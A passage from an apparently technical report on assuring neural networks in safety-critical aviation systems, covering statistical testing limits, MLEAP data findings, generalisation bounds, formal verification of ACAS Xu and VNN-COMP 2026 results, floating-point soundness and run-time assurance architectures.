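| Range limit before each ReLU | Detects 8 | Detects only values outside the range | About 300 comparisons beside 5,300 multiplications |
| Running the network twice | Detects none if both runs read the same weight, all 16 if each has its own copy | Detects most temporary faults | At least twice the running time |

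A check for infinity or NaN, like the one in NVIDIA's runtime, would detect none of these 16 flips, because every altered weight is still a finite number. If the adviser verifies its checksum once a second, it can still give up to 20 wrong recommendations before detecting a damaged weight.

For the adviser, error-correcting memory and a regular checksum would deal with most weight errors with little overhead. A more critical function also needs protection from processor faults. One option is a lockstep processor, in which two cores execute the same program and circuits compare their outputs. This avoids the doubled running time of executing the program twice on one core, but it requires a second core. The comparison also won't reveal errors already in the weights, because both cores use the same weights and will repeat those errors.

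## How much can testing show about a model?

A network that runs on time and survives bit flips can still give wrong answers. For most models, the main evidence of correctness is a test score, and the conclusions it can support depend on how many tests were run and how the testers chose them.

### Why the answer is about 3/*p*

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet in service, and testers draw *n* inputs at random from the same source. It passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

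$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below *p* takes exactly 2,995 tests without a failure for *p* = 0.001, and 299,572 for *p* = 0.00001. The 95% describes the test procedure, which a model that fails at rate *p* or worse would pass at most one time in twenty.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as an established technique in mechanical and electrical engineering. It cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula gives 22, so the smaller number presumably relies on further assumptions about the system.

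Raising the confidence level requires comparatively little extra testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) puts the factor in front of 1/*p* between 2.99 and 9.21, with the upper figure corresponding to 99.99% confidence. A test can also allow some failures if the testers set the limit in advance. Allowing one failure raises the factor from 3 to about 4.7. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), a network is tested on 100,000 images of stop signs and must miss fewer than 149. With 148 misses, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.17%.

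Testing becomes impractical when *p* is small. The usual aviation target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that an airliner type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million to a billion flights in service. A thousand flights without failure support an upper limit of only 0.3% on the probability of failure per flight. Under the paper's approach, certification needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation, and that experience then supports the next six months with a larger fleet. This argument depends on initial confidence,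 gained through software assurance, that the program probably has no faults, which nobody can claim for a pedestrian detector with a known miss rate.

### What the formula takes for granted

Test data has to resemble the inputs a model will receive in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could calculate this by reweighting their results for cats and dogs, but only if they knew that ratio.

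Reweighting also assumes that the network does equally well on all cats. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) objects that a measured failure rate doesn't carry over to the whole input space, because machine learning failures aren't equally likely everywhere.

The result also holds only inside the operational design domain. If a car spends 1% of its time outside the domain, the overall failure rate could be up to one percentage point higher than the test result.

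Video breaks the assumption of independence. In the stop-sign example from the car industry, the camera takes about 173 pictures of each sign as the car approaches. If the network misses a sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. For *n* frames in groups of *m*, with correlation *ρ* between failures in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

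With *ρ* = 0.8, 3,000 frames provide only as much evidence as about 22 independent tests, so a perfect score supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 13%, rather than below 0.1%. Even with *ρ* = 0.1, the frames are equivalent to only 165 independent tests. Testers who want 3,000 independent tests therefore need close to 3,000 different signs, preferably on different roads and days.

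Test labels have to be more accurate than the model. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 tests. Reviewers can correct those labels by checking the 30 or so cases where the network and the label disagree.

Finally, the developers must not tune the model on the test set. Once they have looked at the model's failures on that set and retrained to remove them, the formula no longer applies to the set.

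### From an operating domain to a list of tests

Testers have to turn the description of an operational design domain, such as "taxiing at these airports in this weather", into conditions they can count. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues do this in *Runway Sign Classifier* for a second version of their airport-sign detector, intended for DAL C. Their data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tag every image with its conditions, and a tool then charts how many images meet each requirement.

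The requirements list 20 conditions, which give 1,296 combinations. They cover each condition only separately, so a dataset could satisfy all 20 without containing a picture of fog at dusk. The distance bands run from 10 to 16 metres, although the system is supposed to read signs up to 75 metres away. A chart of the requirements can't show that gap, because no data requirement covers the longer distances.

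Wiesbrock adds probabilities to such a list. For an automatic train, the modeller divides track into classes by length and curvature, signals by type and distance, and weather by kind. The modeller then estimates how often each class occurs and describes the dependencies between classes, for example that high-speed lines have no tight curves. An algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Testers draw combinations according to these probabilities and pick exact values within each class.

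Wiesbrock would keep splitting the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible systematically. The approach still has an advantage, because an assessor can dispute a stated probability more easily than a collection of images.

A representative sample says little about rare conditions. If snow makes up 1% of operations, only 30 of 3,000 tests will be in snow, and 30 passes support a failure rate in snow below about 10%. Testers can run many more snow tests and then weight the results:

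$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $w_k$ is how often condition *k* occurs and $p_k$ is the failure rate in it. For safety they should also report each $p_k$ separately.

### What MLEAP found about data

MLEAP, the research project that EASA managed, tried such methods on three aviation applications. The first transcribes radio calls between pilots and controllers, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. The second looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third replaces the large look-up table in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, with 45 small networks.

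In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues measured the completeness of the data (whether they cover the whole domain) and their representativeness (whether they do so in realistic proportions). They identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties. None of the methods they tested isolated even a few of the factors, and all needed expert interpretation. Methods for tables and images gave some useful results, but those for speech did not.

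The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), shows how much representativeness can matter. Airbus trained a speech model on a collection of recordings from French airports only. On test recordings from the same collection, the model got 11.4% of words wrong, which was close to the target. On recordings from other airports, with other accents and equipment, it got 91.1% wrong, a failure the first test did not reveal.

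The lightning test used only six photographs, with 13 marked strikes. One network had a precision of 98.9%, and the researchers concluded that it met the target. But it found only five of the 13 strikes, a recall of 38.5%, and an inspector needs to know about the other eight. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 14% to 68%, so the test is too small even to rank the candidate networks reliably.

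Adding altered copies of existing images to the training data helped only up to a point. Researchers added rotated and shifted copies to 60,000 images from a standard clothing dataset. Test error was lowest with 40,000 copies and rose again once copies outnumbered originals, because the training data no longer resembled the test data.

### Generalisation bounds

The simplest generalisation bound (a limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs) follows from the same kind of reasoning as the 3/*p* rule. For one fixed network and *n* independent examples, the probability that the measured error rate is too low by more than *ε* is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training, however, selects one network from *M* possible ones, and it may select one that merely got lucky on the training data. To cover every possible choice, the bound multiplies that probability by *M*. Setting the result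 equal to *δ*, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The cruise adviser's 5,451 weights and biases, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow $2^{174{,}432}$ networks, so ln *M* is about 121,000. With ten million training examples and *δ* = 0.05, the gap is at most 7.8 percentage points. For a network with 7 million weights and 3,659 training images, the bound is about 14,600 percentage points, which is correct but useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

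MLEAP used more refined bounds, some of which take account of the trained weights or the course of training. Four of them, calculated after training, gave these results:

| Application | Parameters | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one network | About 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Dent detection | About 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Speech recognition | About 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |

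These bounds apply to the loss, the error measure that training minimises. In the experiment with clothing pictures, the observed gap was at most 0.4, so the bounds for the two large networks are far too loose to support any claim. The researchers estimate that tight bounds would need more than a billion training examples. The bounds for ACAS Xu were tighter because each of its small networks had over 13 million examples. However, a small average error doesn't guarantee that ACAS Xu gives the right command, since the scores of two manoeuvres can differ by as little as 1%.

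Shrinking the network helps. When the researchers cut the clothing classifier from 8.3 million parameters to 425,000, one bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, but accuracy on the test images also fell, from 91% to 89%.

A separate test set avoids the problem. The testers evaluate one finished network, so *M* is 1, and 3,000 independent examples limit the gap to 2.2 percentage points whatever the network's size. For a large network, a training-based bound is thousands of times looser and seems to give an applicant nothing extra, except perhaps a way to compare designs before training. Neither calculation would have protected the speech model, because both assume that future inputs come from the same source as the data.

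### Stability and robustness

EASA also wants evidence that training is stable, meaning that a small change in the data doesn't produce a very different model. MLEAP tested this on a heart rhythm classifier with more than 500,000 data points. Removing a single training example and retraining moved the accuracy on test data by around ten percentage points in either direction. The check was impractical for the large speech models, which didn't fit in the memory of the project's graphics processor. The researchers estimated that one training run on ordinary processors would take 2,000 days. An authority that wanted to repeat the applicant's check would need equally expensive computers.

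Robustness tests disturb the inputs in ways that the operating domain allows. The dent detector's performance collapsed when the researchers added motion blur to its 522 test images. The speech models performed reasonably well until the recordings were about 25% shorter than normal, as if the speakers were talking faster. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but the result depends on which disturbances the testers thought of. Adding noise in the heart-rhythm study also exposed wrong diagnoses in the dataset, in several of the recordings whose classification changed easily.

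EASA says the findings will support its AI rulemaking and its work with the committee drafting ED-324. The consortium's views are not official EASA positions.

### The airport-sign detector from start to finish

Dmitriev and colleagues published an unusually complete account of testing for the DAL D version of their detector. The network must meet the 95% accuracy requirement, find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, handle at least three signs in one image, and work in normal light and clear visibility.

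No public collection of airport sign pictures existed, so a script placed a virtual camera in front of signs at four airports in the FlightGear simulator and labelled the pictures automatically. The developers kept 500 pictures and randomly assigned 55% to training, 15% to validation and 30% to testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted if the network named the right class of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images together.

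This is enough for the objectives of DO-178C at level D, which ask for tests of every requirement but set no sample size. As statistical evidence it is much weaker:

- The developers examined failures on the test images, corrected the data and retrained until the score was high enough. The simulated test set had become part of the tuning.
- The script photographed each sign from several positions, and a random split can put views of the same sign in both the training and test sets.
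- The score is called precision, but the formula divides correct detections by the number of real signs, which makes it recall. False detections don't lower it.
- A separate set covers darkness, poor visibility and objects that only look like signs. There the network passes if it reports nothing, so one that never detected anything would score 100%.
- The study gives no separate score for the real frames. Even 50 passes out of 50 would support only a failure rate below 5.8%, and the requirement allows 5%. It would take 59.
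- The developers later used the real frames for further training, which left no independent real images for testing the retrained network.

They present the real-world test as a demonstration of the concept and leave the right ratio of real to simulated images to future work. They also ran the network on a PC, without the camera or the target computer, reasoning that ordinary methods cover those.

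### What simulation adds

The FlightGear script produced about 30 labelled pictures a minute. At that rate, 300,000 would take a week, so the sample size for *p* = 0.00001 stops being an obstacle. Simulation also lets testers stage events that would be dangerous or rare on a real taxiway, and the positions of the signs are known exactly. (Automatic labels can still be wrong. Some of the detector's early failures came from badly placed boxes.)

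A perfect score on 300,000 simulated pictures limits the failure rate in the simulator. The real rate is

$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} + d,$$

where *d* is the difference between the two, and more simulation can't make *d* any smaller or better known. If the only real evidence is 50 frames without a failure, the limit on the real rate is still 5.8%. To do better, testers have to run the same frozen model on matching real and simulated scenes and show that it succeeds and fails on the same ones.

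MLEAP reports figures on how simulated data can mislead. It compared two speech models of the same design, one trained on a Czech collection of radio calls and the other on that collection plus simulated calls, which contain very little noise.

| Training data | Wrong words, Airbus recordings | Wrong words, other airports |
|---|---|---|
| Czech collection | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| Czech collection and simulated calls | 43.7% | 45.5% |

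The additional data made the model about nine percentage points worse on both sets of real recordings. The researchers suggest the missing noise was the cause, but one comparison can't establish that. The simulated data was also used for training, not testing, so the result doesn't directly measure how far a simulated test score would be from a real one.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real target computer to a simulated aircraft and surroundings. It can expose late answers, conversion errors and mismatched interfaces that a test on a PC would miss. The simulation also responds to the computer's outputs, so if the detector misses a stop sign and the simulated aircraft rolls on, the next images show the consequences, which stored images can't do. But the tests normally run in real time, so 3,000 hours of testing take 125 days on one test bench. If the simulator feeds its images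 straight into the computer, the tests also bypass the camera, and a dirty lens or low sun will affect the network only if someone has modelled it.

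## What can be proved about a model?

However many inputs testers try, an untested one can still produce a wrong answer. Formal verification deals with a whole region of inputs at once. An engineer specifies the region, $D_{\text{in}}$, and the acceptable outputs, $D_{\text{out}}$, and tries to prove about the network *f* that

$$\text{for every } x \in D_{\text{in}}, \quad f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

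For the cruise adviser, the region could contain every permitted combination of mass, wind and temperature, and the acceptable outputs could be all flight levels up to the certified ceiling. A program called a verifier then looks for a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region with an unacceptable output. It may run out of time before finding either.

### A network small enough to check by hand

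This network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU nodes and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The claim to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is bound propagation, which calculates the range of each value from the ranges of the values before it. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each node lies between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range doesn't prove the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because no input gives 2. The upper bound is too high because the calculation treats the two nodes as unrelated. In fact, the first node reaches 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the second only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

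Better versions keep the relationship by bounding each node with a straight line. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2, so

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel out, which proves the claim. The lines are still loose for most inputs (when $x_1 = x_2$, *y* is 0 but the bound is 1), and in a deep network the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

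Branch and bound splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second node is 0 and *y* is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first node is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. These two cases cover all inputs, so they also prove the claim. A verifier can split the input ranges instead. If it splits the range of $x_1$ at 0.5, simple interval bounds give at most 1.5 in each half, which is just enough to prove the claim. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, but an image has thousands, so verifiers of image networks usually split on the nodes.

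Constraint solving instead searches for a counterexample, an input with *y* above 1.5. The solver considers each ReLU as either active (*z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*) or inactive (*z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0). Once every ReLU's state is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Two of the four combinations are the cases above. The other two require $x_1 = x_2$, which makes *y* zero. No combination allows *y* above 1.5, so there is no counterexample.

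*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim. Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete, as the interval calculation showed. Constraint solving and branch-and-bound are complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time, because such a network has a finite number of activation patterns.

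That number can double with every node, so the work can grow exponentially. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means no known method is always fast. The proof shows how to encode any logic puzzle of a standard type as a network, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve all those puzzles quickly. In practice, verifiers avoid most of the cases by using bounds to show that many nodes are always active or always inactive in the region.

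### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table took more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified avionics computers have little memory. The developers first replaced it with one neural network and then, for speed, with 45 smaller ones that together need less than 3 megabytes.

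Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has six layers of 50 ReLU nodes and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

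The networks can be better than the table between its stored points, but they could also give advice there that nobody has checked. Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such simulation insufficient for networks and wrote a constraint solver, Reluplex, to check them.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a ReLU node's output to be inconsistent with its input. Suppose it must find an input of the small network above for which *y* is at least 0.5. It could start with every value at 0 and raise *y* to 0.5, which requires $h_1$ to be 0.5. The node is now inconsistent, because its input $x_1 - x_2$ is still 0. Reluplex repairs it by raising $x_1$ to 0.5, which satisfies all the constraints without splitting the node into cases. It splits a node only if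 it has repaired that node five times and still has no answer.

The team checked ten properties:

| Situation | Required advice or score | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
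| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
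| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Far-away intruder, another network | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing altogether. On eight simpler queries, the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

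The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input for which the network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was also refuted, but the developers decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

The proofs also cover less than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only to intruders that are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying fast.

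Later tools are far faster. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses 186 versions of these queries, with properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved every query within the limit of 116 seconds each, showing that 139 of the claims hold and 47 don't. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for most queries, though on much more powerful hardware than was usual in 2017. It uses linear bounds and branch and bound, which graphics processors can calculate for many cases at once. The original approach also has successors, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) for convolutional networks.

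### The network and the aircraft together

None of the ten properties covers whether the two aircraft will collide, because that depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Closed-loop analysis therefore combines the network with a model of the aircraft's motion. It starts from a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates every output the network could give, works out where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats. If the resulting sets never include a collision and the motion model is right, no flight that begins in the starting set can end in a collision during the period analysed.

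Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft back to the centreline. Once a second it reads the sideways offset *x*, in metres, and moves the aircraft by *u*. A verifier has proved that *u* is always within 0.1 of −0.5*x*. The next offset is *x* + *u*, so

$$|x_{\text{next}}| \le 0.5\,|x| + 0.1.$$

An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the centreline is within 0.6 metres of it after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and the limit approaches 0.2.

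An analysis that used only the ranges of *x* and *u* would go wrong in the same way as the interval calculation above. With *x* between −1 and 1 and *u* between −0.6 and 0.6, it would put the aircraft up to 1.6 metres off after one second and up to 2.5 after two. This error carries into every later step, so closed-loop tools have to track how the network's output depends on the aircraft's state.

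In one VNN-COMP benchmark, tools must determine whether a taxiing controller's output stays within a stated distance of a linear formula, the kind of fact used in this example. Nine tools answered all 60 queries correctly.

ACAS Xu is harder because its advice jumps between five options. The network may advise a left turn from some positions in a set and a right turn from others, and the analysis has to follow both. The advice also determines which of the 45 networks is used next. Over ten steps, there could in principle be $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, sequences of advice. The analyst must also assume how the intruder will fly, and a proof that assumes it flies straight doesn't apply if it turns.

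A proof can also cover unlimited time if engineers find a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, somewhat like its energy. If the number falls at every step, the system settles down. In VNN-COMP 2026, two tools solved all 80 queries of this type about a quadrotor drone's controller, confirming 68 and refuting 12. The benchmark simulates the drone's motion with a second small network trained to imitate the physics, so the proof does not cover errors in that imitation.

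### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools are listed for VNN-COMP 2026, whereas *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before. Of the 3,373 queries in the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92%) and PyRAT 2,679 (79%). The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

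| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
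| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, partly because some of the queries on it let only a few pixels change. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but their calculations include products and exponentials, which are harder to bound than ReLU.

Wrong answers matter more for safety than unsolved queries. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, in a set of queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. A false proof is much worse, because engineers can detect a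 bad counterexample by running the network on it.

False proofs can also go undetected in the scores. The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer queries hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The people who set the transformer queries had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score.

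Vibecheck came second in the competition and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write most of it. An aviation authority would want stronger evidence than a good competition result before trusting such a tool, whether an AI or people wrote it.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds after nearly every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple counterexample. The SoftSign function,

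$$\frac{x}{|x| + 1},$$

never decreases as *x* increases, and this is easy to prove over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for *x* = 15, but about 0.93749994 for *x* = 15.00000286. When the program adds 1 to the slightly larger input, it has to round the sum, and it rounds up. The denominator therefore grows too much and the result falls.

Szász and colleagues show that somebody can deliberately make the gap much larger than a difference in the last digit. They built networks that behave well as formulas but differently on computers that add numbers in a certain order or at a certain precision. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for the networks as they actually ran. More exact arithmetic in the verifiers wouldn't have helped, because they would still have analysed the formula.

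Their result matters most when the order of additions can vary from run to run, as it can on a graphics processor. A frozen C program on a single core is an easier case. If the compiler keeps the order fixed, a verifier can calculate its intervals in the same order and at the same precision, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds then hold for the program itself.

Engineers can also leave a margin. If the program's output never differs from the formula's by more than *ε*, then a proof that the formula stays below 1.5 − *ε* guarantees that the program stays below 1.5. The small network's proved limit is 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5. For a choice between scores, as in ACAS Xu, the best score has to lead by more than 2*ε*, because each score may be off by *ε*. The engineers have to prove that the error stays within *ε* for all inputs in the region, which is usually easier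 for integer arithmetic. A margin doesn't help with the SoftSign claim, which compares outputs that differ by less than the rounding error.

A more direct remedy is to verify the C code with general software verifiers, which take rounding into account. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3% and none in the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They also couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tools had improved since an earlier version of the benchmark came out, but they are not ready for a network like the cruise adviser's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of a more specialised line of work that uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

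Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

VNN-COMP had a related problem because its organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. One tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the claim.

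A second program can guard against errors in the verifier if the verifier writes out its proof. For the small network, the proof would list the two cases and, for each, the inequalities that rule out a counterexample. In the first case they are

$$y = x_1 - x_2, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 0.$$

Adding them up gives *y* ≤ 1, which contradicts *y* > 1.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right, which it can do with exact fractions. It can be a short program even if the verifier is enormous, so it should be much easier to review or qualify. Who or what wrote the verifier would also matter less. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but don't require them yet. The checked proof would still apply only to the formula, so engineers would need one of the other remedies for the program's rounding.

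### No formula for a pedestrian

Verifying a pedestrian detector would mean proving that the network reports a pedestrian for every image that contains one. Nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixel values, so there is no precise claim for a verifier to check.

Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a proof about the real world into three parts. The first shows that the whole system is safe if the component does its job. The second shows that a network whose inputs and outputs satisfy a certain mathematical property will do that job in practice. The third shows that the network satisfies that property. The slides list the method for the second part only as "???".

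Proofs about vision networks therefore mostly cover small changes to a particular picture. The engineer takes an image *c* that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that the answer stays the same for every image *x* with

$$|x_i - c_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } i.$$

This needs no definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled *c*. But it doesn't cover a different photograph, and a photograph of a woman with an umbrella differs from one of a woman without an umbrella by far more than *ε*.

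Even these modest claims are hard to prove. One set of networks in VNN-COMP 2026 was trained to be robust and easier to verify. One of them correctly classified 85% of the unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the images that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255, a change people can hardly see. A narrower network classified 84% of the unaltered images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the result for 66%. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, accuracy was about 57% and the proved share about 35%.

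The road-sign benchmark is closer to the task in a car, but the tools proved nothing on it. They found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries and left the other nine open. Another benchmark uses camera movement instead of pixel changes, which is more realistic, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 queries. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

The objection is much weaker for the many embedded networks that don't process images, because engineers can write requirements for a controller or a physical estimate using quantities that have units. Collins Aerospace, for example, gave VNN-COMP a set of networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The claims about them include limits on how far the estimate may move when sensor readings change, and ranges it must stay in under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 queries. Another benchmark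 checks whether a network's plan for a power grid respects the physical limits of the lines and generators, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 queries.

The cruise adviser belongs in this group. The requirement that it never recommend an altitude above the certified ceiling is a simple inequality, and so is a limit on how much the recommendation may change for one degree of temperature. With five inputs and 150 ReLU nodes, the example network is about half the size of one ACAS Xu network, so current tools could probably prove or disprove such claims quickly. Proving that the advice saves fuel is harder, because the verifier would also need a formula for the slower algorithm or for a good approximation of it.

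Researchers have tried to bring cameras into this group by adding a model of what the camera sees. The taxiing benchmark uses a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, so engineers can state the claim in metres and degrees. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but engineers need data and tests to determine whether those images include a wet taxiway at dusk.

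## Can conventional code around a model carry the safety claim?

If engineers can't prove that a network's answers are right, they can try to make its wrong answers harmless. For the cruise adviser, a few lines of conventional code can withhold any recommendation above the certified ceiling. Testers can verify this code completely, so the pilot never receives advice above the ceiling, whatever the network computes. The check doesn't show whether the advice saves fuel.

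Withholding the output is enough here because the pilot can fly without the advice. If a network steers the aircraft, something else has to steer or stop the aircraft as soon as the network is cut off. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, or the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a model that proposes commands, a verified monitor that checks for imminent violations of the safety limits, and a verified switch that can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. The X-62A's safety trip worked on this principle.

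The untrusted controller can also be a person, such as the pilot of a US Air Force F-16. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an onboard system takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

### When the fallback has to take over

The monitor must act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a runway at 10 metres per second, and the aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. The fallback is to brake in a straight line. GPS readings show the aircraft heading 5° away from the centreline. Engineers work backwards from the 6-metre limit:

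1. The reading is slightly old, the monitor runs at intervals, and the brakes take time to act. If these delays add up to 0.5 seconds, the aircraft travels 5 metres before it starts to slow down.
2. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, which makes 30 in total.
3. The network could turn the aircraft further before the brakes act, and the heading reading could be slightly wrong. With 2° added for both, the aircraft drifts 30 × sin 7° ≈ 3.7 metres sideways before it stops.
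4. The GPS position could be wrong by 0.5 metres.

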